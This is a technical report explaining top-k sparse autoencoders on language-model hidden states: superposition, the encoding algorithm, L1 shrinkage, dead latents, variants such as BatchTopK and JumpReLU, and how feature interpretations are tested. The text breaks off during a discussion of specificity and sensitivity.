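# Top-k sparse autoencoders on language model hidden states: reconstruction, features and the evidence for interpretability

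## Hidden states, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each of the larger model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed, learned set of thousands or millions. A top-k sparse autoencoder uses exactly k directions for each vector, whereas earlier versions used a varying number and relied on an L1 penalty during training to keep it low. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that the active directions give a readable account of what the vector represents. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

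### The vector behind each token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block adds information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. The vector after layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the attention blocks and MLPs of layers 1 to 10 have added.

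*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation vector. The term also covers the vector inside an MLP, which some of the early studies used. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small models from the open Pythia family, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

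An MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one, and all of them have to pass their results on through that one vector.

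### Why single neurons make poor units

Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning, because ReLU acts on each one separately and so gives each a special role in the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such role. If we rotated the whole space, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect any individual coordinate to mean anything.

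In practice, most neurons are also hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of context, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing this neuron fire narrows the text to one of those four kinds, but reveals little about what the model will do with it. In an older example, a single neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars.

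### Two hypotheses

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on two separate claims, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) bases its approach on both.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a feature (a property of the text, or of the model's own computation) as a direction in the space of hidden states. A stronger feature moves the state further along its direction, and the contributions of all the features present add up. The best-known evidence is older than transformers. In some word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen". The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to hidden state has to be linear.

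Researchers still disagree about what the hypothesis requires. Some require only that each feature lies along a one-dimensional direction, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out, while others also require that scaling the vector scales the feature. A city's coordinates might meet only the first requirement. A model could encode a coordinate as a position along a line, but doubling that number gives a different place, and it is hard to see what "twice as much" of the feature would be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts have linear directions. They also list a number of counterexamples, so they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation for some settings.

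According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another, so when one is present, others seem to be slightly present too.

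For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, have length one and are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the state is d₁. The dot product of the state with each direction gives a reading for each feature, here 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, and the difference is interference. A ReLU sets both to zero, which leaves the correct readings, 1, 0 and 0.

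The features fit only while they rarely occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, which leaves features 1 and 2 at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, their vectors cancel, the state is zero and no method can recover the features from it.

Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a network trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart,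 so the interference between them is positive, about 0.31. A ReLU alone lets this interference through, but a small negative constant added before the ReLU can remove it. In companion experiments, a version with no ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real models.

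*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k of them are present in any one text. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a number on the order of k·log(m/k) is enough, a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. If a single dot product has to be enough to read each feature, the requirement rises to roughly k²·log m, and the paper proves that one cannot do much better. That many dimensions are enough because suitably scaled random directions can be chosen so that the dot product of any two is smaller than ε/k. With k features present, the interference on any reading then adds up to less than ε. For a million features with ten present at a time, the two formulas give about 115 and 1,380, though both leave out constant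 factors, so only the gap between them means much. Under either formula, a hidden state can store many more features than it has dimensions when few are present at a time.

A model may be able to use superposition without doing so, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues add that sparse methods can find interpretable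 features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not show that a model uses it.

### A dictionary larger than the space

If both hypotheses hold, at least roughly, then a hidden state x has a decomposition of this form:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + error

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length one, each f is a strength that is zero or positive, and the error is the part of x that the other terms don't capture. In an autoencoder, each pair of f and d belongs to one unit of the wide middle layer. The early papers call that unit a "feature", which confuses it with the property it is supposed to represent. This report uses "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the property. The vector d is the latent's decoder direction, and the set of all these directions is the dictionary. Dictionary learning is the task of finding the directions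 and strengths from examples of x alone.

Superposition requires more directions than dimensions, so a vector does not determine a unique set of strengths. The run that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely has vectors of 512 numbers and a dictionary of 4,096 directions. Finding the strengths for one vector means solving 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If strengths could be negative, any exact solution would belong to a family of solutions with at least 3,584 free dimensions. The same problem occurs with the three directions in the plane. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all reconstruct the same state perfectly, but only one feature is present in the first solution and all three are present in the others.

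Choosing the sparsest solution, the one with the fewest active directions, leaves only (1, 0, 0). In general, if two different codes, each with at most k active directions, gave the same state, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. So if no 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly dependent, a state can have at most one code with k or fewer active directions.

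Limiting the number of active directions reduces accuracy. For example, if only one direction can be active, the best available code for the state d₁ + d₂ is half of d₁ or half of d₂. Either one leaves an error of length 0.87 on a state of length 1. Choosing how many directions to allow therefore means trading fidelity against a short, readable list.

Finding the sparsest code is also difficult, because the exact problem is NP-hard and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Traditional dictionary learning runs an approximate search for each new vector. A sparse autoencoder instead trains an encoder, a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear step, that estimates all the strengths in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly because it could handle 8 billion training vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot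 use. An encoder built much like an MLP layer should be about as able to pick features out of a hidden state as the model's own next layer. Garg and colleagues prove a gap between unrestricted and linear decoding, which makes this worry precise.

### From photographs to language models

The idea came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) treated small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One of the penalties they tried, the absolute value of each coefficient, is the L1 penalty of the later autoencoders. From patches of 16 by 16 pixels, their system learned 192 patterns, most of them small edges at particular places, angles and scales. These resemble the patterns that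 drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, a standard method that requires directions to be at right angles, had not produced them. The system also recovered the components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from components they chose. In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) were particularly interested in using more patterns than dimensions, where sparsity means that only the patterns needed for a given image are active.

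Soon after the toy models, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), at the research company Conjecture, trained a neural network to recover known directions from artificial hidden states. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made these states from twice as many directions as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. The network was a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and its dictionary matched the original directions well, which somewhat surprised them. The match remained good when the strength of the penalty varied almost tenfold, and a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary still contained nearly all the true directions.

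They found that when the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs accurately but learned the wrong directions. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the features are right, and in a real language model nobody knows the true directions to check them against. When the three tried the method on a small six-layer transformer, the results differed enough from those on artificial data that they would not say whether it had worked. Cunningham's and Bricken's groups took up that question in 2023.

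### Measuring a reconstruction

Studies of sparse autoencoders report the same few metrics. One is L0, the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in hidden states that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the states from their mean. If explained variance is 70%, the average squared error is 30% of that average squared distance.

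Loss recovered measures how much the reconstruction error harms the language model's predictions. Researchers replace the hidden state with its reconstruction and compare the resulting increase in loss with the increase from replacing it with zeros. In the main run of Bricken and colleagues, loss recovered was 79%, which means that the reconstruction increased the loss 21% as much as zeroing the MLP's activations did. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat. Zeroing a whole residual stream ruins nearly every prediction, so an autoencoder trained there can score very high and still make the model noticeably worse.

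Explained variance and loss recovered both tend to improve as L0 increases, so neither is very informative without the corresponding L0. Designers of a top-k autoencoder set L0 in advance, at k for every token, whereas with an L1 penalty they can only influence the average L0 indirectly.

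## How a top-k autoencoder rebuilds one hidden state

A top-k autoencoder processes each hidden state separately, using two matrix multiplications with a selection step between them. Makhzani and Frey introduced the method for small images, such as handwritten digits, in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adapted it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and their version is described here.

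### The algorithm

Take a hidden state x of d numbers and a dictionary of n directions, with n much larger than d. The autoencoder does the following:

1. It subtracts a bias b, a learned vector that starts near the centre of the data.
2. It multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_enc, which has one row per latent. The dot product of a row with x − b is that latent's pre-activation.
3. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets all the others to zero. This gives the code z, a list of n strengths of which at most k are not zero.
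4. It multiplies z by the decoder matrix W_dec, whose columns are the decoder directions. This adds up the k chosen directions, each weighted by its strength.
5. It adds b back.

In symbols:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The main training loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². It needs no sparsity term because step 3 enforces sparsity directly. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the selected values so that no strength is negative. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, since the k largest of many thousands of pre-activations are almost always positive.

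Gradient descent trains the autoencoder by adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Only the k selected latents contribute to x̂, so each token produces a gradient only for their encoder rows and decoder columns, and for b. The selection has no gradient, so training doesn't account for whether another latent would have reduced the error more. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with k = 32, the average latent receives a gradient from one token in 1,024. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens, so such a latent receives a gradient from about 128 tokens per batch.

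Makhzani and Frey kept the encoder matrix equal to the transpose of the decoder matrix throughout training. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder this way but then let the two matrices change separately.

### Three directions in a plane

The method can go wrong with the three directions from the previous section, any two of which have a dot product of −0.5. If the decoder holds these directions, the encoder is the decoder's transpose, and b is zero, then each pre-activation is the dot product of the state with one direction.

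Suppose the state is 3d₁ + d₂, so that feature 1 is present at strength 3, feature 2 at strength 1, and feature 3 is absent. The pre-activations are:

- latent 1: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- latent 2: −1.5 + 1 = −0.5
- latent 3: −1.5 − 0.5 = −2

With k = 1, the reconstruction is 2.5d₁. The squared length of the state is 7 and that of the error is 0.75, so the autoencoder has rebuilt 89% of the squared length. Feature 2 is still missing, though, and the strength of feature 1 is a sixth too low.

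Raising k to 2 does not improve the reconstruction. The next-largest value, feature 2's, is −0.5, because the interference from feature 1 (−1.5) outweighs feature 2's own contribution (+1). A ReLU sets this value to zero, so the reconstruction stays the same. Without a ReLU, the decoder adds −0.5d₂, which points in the wrong direction, and the share of squared length rebuilt drops to 75%.

An exact search would try every pair of directions with strengths of zero or more, find the strengths 3 and 1, and rebuild the state perfectly. The error therefore comes from the encoder, not the dictionary. In a dictionary of realistic size, negative values rarely get into the top k. A more likely error is that a latent for an absent feature ranks above a latent for a weak feature that is present, because the absent feature's direction overlaps with those of several present features.

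Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which choosing the k largest values does find the right set. Suppose the state is a sum of exactly k directions, with strengths running from z₁, the largest, down to z_k, the smallest. Let μ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest pre-activations belong to exactly the k directions that are present. To see why, note that one feature can shift the reading of another by at most μz₁. A direction that is present therefore reads at least z_k − (k − 1)μz₁, and one that is absent reads at most kμz₁. The condition keeps the former above the latter.

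In the plane, μ is 0.5. With k = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is at most 0.5, so the condition fails. The condition is also hard to meet in real dictionaries. One of Gao's autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions. For any arrangement of that many directions, μ is at least about 0.036 (the Welch bound), so the condition can hold for at most 14 active directions, and only if they are all equally strong. But k is typically 32 or more. Top-k selection may still work well at those settings, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the true directions.

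### One pass against a search

A better-trained encoder could fix the example state, but only by making errors on other states. For latent 1 to measure the strength of feature 1 without interference from feature 2, its encoder row must be perpendicular to d₂. To avoid interference from feature 3 as well, the row must also be perpendicular to d₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. An encoder tuned to mixtures of features 1 and 2 would correctly give strengths of 3 and 1 for the example state, but for the state 3d₁ + d₃ it would give feature 1 a strength of 2 instead of 3.

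O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. When there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, an encoder made of one matrix and a simple nonlinear step must get some states wrong, even where a full search could recover every one. This is because all n pre-activations are computed from the same d numbers, so they can vary in only d independent ways. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder learns a single mapping during training instead of running a new search for each state. The gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code every time (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026).

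Matching pursuit is a low-compute compromise between one pass and an exhaustive search. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds an autoencoder around it. The procedure picks the direction that best matches the state, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. On the state 3d₁ + d₂ it begins, like top-k, with 2.5d₁. The remainder is 0.5d₁ + d₂, whose dot product with d₂ is +0.75, so the procedure can now detect feature 2. Two steps rebuild 97% of the squared length. If the procedure continues and can reuse directions, the strengths converge to 3 and 1.

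The evidence that a stronger encoder finds better codes is clearer than the evidence that it finds better features. O'Neill and colleagues made artificial data from 16 independent features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When neither the dictionary nor the codes were known in advance, an iterative search matched the true feature strengths over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder. They also trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 small and had a language model describe a sample of latents, then predict from the descriptions where each latent would fire. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 0.83 for one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. An iterative search scored no better than the ordinary autoencoder, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not trained it well.

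Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder would find features the language model cannot use. The 0.83 figure does not rule this out, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the model does not use it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a reason to take this worry seriously. Their artificial data has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many are special cases of others. They trained dictionaries with only 4,096 latents because they assumed that real dictionaries are also too small. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance of the five methods they compared, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When they put the features in fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose even as its match with the true features got worse. Explained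 variance fell for every other method. They think matching pursuit's more flexible search uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. O'Neill's artificial features were few and independent, so the two results do not contradict each other, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's setting is probably closer to a language model.

### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong parts

An autoencoder can also rebuild a state in this plane with low error without finding the directions that compose it. We can add a fourth direction to the dictionary, m = (3d₁ + d₂)/√7, which points exactly along the state. Its pre-activation is √7, or about 2.65, which is higher than latent 1's 2.5, so with k = 1 the autoencoder selects m and rebuilds the state perfectly.

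The merged direction gives an ideal result on the usual metrics, with one active latent and no error. The true directions need two active latents to reach zero error. But anyone reading the merged code would see one feature instead of two, and would have no latent that indicates feature 2. If feature 2 often appears alongside feature 1 in this proportion, training at k = 1 will favour the merged direction. More generally, setting k too small encourages such mixtures.

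Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could have a latent for every possible state. It would reconstruct every state perfectly without learning any structure. In a milder case, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained autoencoders that reconstructed accurately but learned the wrong directions.

In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) analyse the trade-off a top-k autoencoder makes between accuracy and a shared dictionary. The autoencoder applies the same matrix and adds the same constant to all states that activate the same k latents, so it divides the space into regions, one for each set of active latents. With k = 1 and the original three directions in the plane, the regions are three 120-degree wedges, and the autoencoder flattens each wedge onto the ray down its middle. Fitting each region separately with its own principal components would minimise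 the error, but the directions in one region would then be unrelated to those in the next. A top-k autoencoder uses the same dictionary for every region, which makes the error larger. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the shared directions mean the same thing wherever they appear, which squared error does not measure.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks the strengths

Cunningham's, Bricken's and Templeton's groups all used a different encoder:

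z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

Here b_enc is a second bias, with one number per latent. A ReLU lets through every positive value, which in a large dictionary could be thousands of them, so training needs another reason to keep most latents at zero. The loss therefore includes a penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. The designers actually want to limit L0, but L0 stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it provides no gradient.

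The L1 penalty also grows with the size of each strength, so minimizing the loss makes strengths too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single latent that should have strength 1. If it has strength f instead, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent gets half its true strength, although full strength would give a perfect reconstruction with the same number of latents. The reduction is λ/2 for any true strength above λ/2, so with λ = 1 a feature at strength 10 loses only 5%. Features below λ/2 are set to zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, had described this effect in language-model autoencoders as feature suppression, but most later work calls it shrinkage.

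Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by running a trained autoencoder on a hidden state and noting which latents were active. They then froze the decoder and that list of latents, and adjusted only the strengths, keeping them positive, to minimise the squared error. If the encoder shrinks the strengths, the adjusted ones should be larger. In ReLU autoencoders they were, on average. In top-k autoencoders the adjustments were smaller and raised the strengths about as often as they lowered them.

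In this test, adjusting the strengths also noticeably reduced the error of the top-k autoencoders, so their one-pass strengths, though unbiased, are not the best available, as expected from the amortisation gap. The adjustment removed only part of the difference in error between the ReLU and top-k autoencoders. The rest must come from which latents are active and which directions the dictionary contains, so the L1 penalty seems to harm those as well, and scaling up the strengths after training would not undo that.

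This makes the strengths in the three founding studies systematically too low and the reconstructions worse than they needed to be. It affects the studies' descriptions of the texts that activate a latent most strongly much less, because subtracting a constant from the strengths doesn't change their order.

To address shrinkage, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues built a gated autoencoder, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents as a ReLU autoencoder for a comparable reconstruction. Top-k autoencoders have no L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that, at the same L0, they reconstruct GPT-2's hidden states about as well as gated autoencoders and better than ReLU autoencoders.

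### Latents that never fire

A latent that never reaches the top k receives no gradient from the main loss, so that loss cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments were dead. Dead latents waste computation and make the dictionary effectively much smaller than its nominal size.

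Makhzani and Frey had the same problem on a smaller scale. They began training with a large k, so that every unit could learn something, and gradually reduced it. Gao and colleagues used two other remedies.

Transposed initialisation starts training with random decoder directions and gives each latent an encoder row that points the same way as its decoder direction. From the start, each latent therefore responds to states that contain its own direction, and adding that direction tends to reduce the error. If the two vectors were unrelated, a latent that fired would usually add something irrelevant to the reconstruction. The gradient would then reduce its strength, and it might soon drop out of the top k permanently.

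The other remedy, called AuxK, is an extra loss that gives dead latents something to do. After the normal reconstruction, the error e = x − x̂ remains. The autoencoder takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. The dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the active ones are missing, and some become useful enough to get back into the top k. AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training. With both remedies in place, 7% of the latents were dead in the largest autoencoder the team trained, which had 16 million.

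AuxK has also worked on vectors other than language-model hidden states. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text search, applies top-k autoencoders with 9,216 latents to embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text. Without AuxK, an average of 2,713 latents were dead at k = 64, 1,296 at k = 128 and 374 at k = 256, so a smaller k leaves more latents unable to learn. AuxK reduced the average to 38 at k = 64 and 184 at k = 128, although results varied considerably between training runs.

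Neither remedy explains why some models produce so many more dead latents than others. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on two models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but over 70% on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. They trace the difference to the average hidden state. In some models, a few dimensions have an average that is very large compared with their variation across tokens. If b has not yet absorbed that average, each latent's pre-activation includes a constant that depends on how its encoder row aligns with the average. If the row points the opposite way, the constant is large and negative on every token, so the latent never fires.

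Top-k selection tended to leave more latents dead at the start of training when the average hidden state was long relative to the typical size of the variation around it. The rank correlation between this ratio and the number of dead latents was 0.89 across 454 combinations of model and layer. Latents can recover once training has moved b close to the average, but this takes too long to be practical when the ratio is high. Subtracting b in step 1 of the algorithm therefore helps to reduce the number of dead latents, and it helps that Gao and colleagues initialize b to the geometric median, a robust kind of average, of a sample of hidden states.

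### The cost of a fixed k

A top-k autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every token. If k is 32, it uses 32 latents for a marker at the start of a text, which carries almost no information, and 32 for a word in the middle of a dense legal argument. Most of the marker's latents have nothing to represent, while the word may need more than 32. Gao and colleagues call this rule probably suboptimal and would rather fix only the average number of latents per token.

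Makhzani and Frey found that allowing slightly more than k latents at test time improves results, and Gao and colleagues confirmed this for language models. Well beyond k, the reconstruction gets substantially worse, although the harm to the language model's predictions is milder. The latents ranked below k for a token had no influence on its reconstruction in training, so training never had to make their values accurate. Including them adds noise, much as adding −0.5d₂ did in the plane. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found a similar break in the effective rank, which estimates how many independent patterns there are in the way latents fire together. For top-k autoencoders, it declined slowly as they allowed more latents, then dropped sharply once the number passed the training value.

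Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, trains the autoencoder for several values of k at once. If L(k) is the squared error with k latents, the new loss might be L(k) + L(4k)/8. With this loss, the reconstruction improves steadily as more latents are allowed, though the error at k itself is slightly higher. One can then also keep every latent whose value exceeds a fixed cut-off, instead of a fixed number of latents, with almost no loss of accuracy. This lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

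*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary between tokens during training as well. For a batch of n tokens, the method keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, a simple one whose largest pre-activations are 5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a complicated one whose largest are 4, 3 and 2. Ordinary top-k keeps 5 and 0.4 for the simple token, and 4 and 3 for the complicated one. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, which gives the simple token one latent and the complicated token three.

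After training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a single cut-off so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They set the cut-off to the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In a trained autoencoder, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts for the token that marks the start of a text. At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed hidden states more accurately than ordinary top-k on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

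A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold θ for every latent. It leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains the advantage over a plain ReLU, which the pentagon from the previous section illustrates. With a bias of −0.31, a ReLU sets the readings of a feature's neighbours to zero, but it also reduces the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold just above 0.31 sets the neighbours to zero and keeps the feature's own reading at 1.

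Top-k keeps the k largest readings, whereas a threshold keeps every reading above a fixed number. If the feature has strength 4, its neighbours' readings rise to 1.24 and pass the threshold, but top-k with k = 1 still keeps only the right latent. Top-k fails when the number of features present differs from k.

The loss used to learn the thresholds is the squared error plus λ times L0, with no L1 term and hence no shrinkage. For a single token, a slight change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all tokens does change, because raising the threshold turns the latent off for the few tokens whose readings are right at the threshold. For each of those tokens, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error rises. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate this tradeoff from the tokens within a narrow band around the threshold, and training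 moves the threshold until the average rise in squared error equals λ.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders with about 131,000 latents reconstructed hidden states at least as accurately as top-k ones, and often slightly more accurately. Human raters found both types' latents about equally interpretable. In both types, less than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret.

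BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well overall. In Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, BatchTopK was better on GPT-2 small at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU degraded the language model's predictions less, except at the smallest k, 16. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the two detected the true features almost equally well when about 20 to 25 latents were active. In practice, BatchTopK is easier to tune because one sets the average L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU requires trying several values of λ to see what L0 each produces.

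## What a feature direction is taken to mean, and how that is tested

Every latent has an encoder direction, a row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, a column of W_dec, which it then adds to the reconstruction. When researchers refer to "the Arabic script direction", they usually mean the decoder direction. But they chose the name by looking at the texts on which the latent fires, and those depend on the encoder.

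A latent's encoder and decoder directions can diverge during training, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines them separately, using only the weights. A language model's embedding matrix gives each input token its starting vector, and its unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The dot products of an encoder direction with the embeddings show which input tokens tend to activate the latent. The dot products of a decoder direction with the unembedding vectors show which next tokens the latent makes more likely.

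Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are close in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, when they tested decoder directions, almost no latents passed in the first layers, but over half did in the last layer. When they tested encoder directions, the share was very high at first and negligible after the first third of the model. Early latents in this model mostly detect input tokens and late ones mostly promote output tokens, so someone who looked only at decoder directions would find the early ones meaningless. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and both tests gave the same pattern, with the highest shares in the earliest and latest layers.

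About 25% of Gemma 2's latents passed the test on the decoder side. That percentage means little by itself, because Liu and Deng set their cut-offs at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cut-offs moderately. The test is also narrow. For example, a latent for sarcasm would fail it, because no set of similar tokens goes with sarcasm.

### Four claims

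Saying that a latent represents Arabic script can mean at least four things, which are often run together. Each is harder to support than the one before:

1. The latent fires on one kind of context that a person can describe. Supporting this takes a sample of texts on which it fires, at all strengths, and a sample of texts in Arabic script, to see how often it stays silent there.
2. Changing the latent changes the output to match. Someone has to intervene in the running model and check, for example, that a stronger latent makes Arabic characters more likely.
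3. The latent is a unit that the model itself computes with. The evidence has to show that later layers respond to this direction in its own right, and not merely to other features that it happens to mix together.
4. The dictionary covers everything in the hidden state. This takes a reconstruction whose error contains nothing the model uses, and an explanation of every latent.

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if people can interpret when each latent is active, if the latent's effects on later layers are consistent with that interpretation, and if the latents explain "a significant portion" of what the layer does. These criteria omit the third claim and weaken the fourth.

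### Specificity and sensitivity

The first claim has two parts, specificity and sensitivity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Machine-learning researchers usually call these precision and recall.

Specificity is much easier to check than sensitivity. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million short texts are about neuroscience, and that a latent fires on 100 texts, 98 of them about neuroscience. Its specificity is 98%, and anyone who reads the 100 texts will conclude that it is a neuroscience latent. But its sensitivity is only 9.8%, because it does not fire on the other 902 neuroscience texts. Those are about one in 1,100 of the 999,900 texts on which it does not fire, so a reader who samples 100 of these at random has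 less than a one in ten chance of seeing even one about neuroscience.

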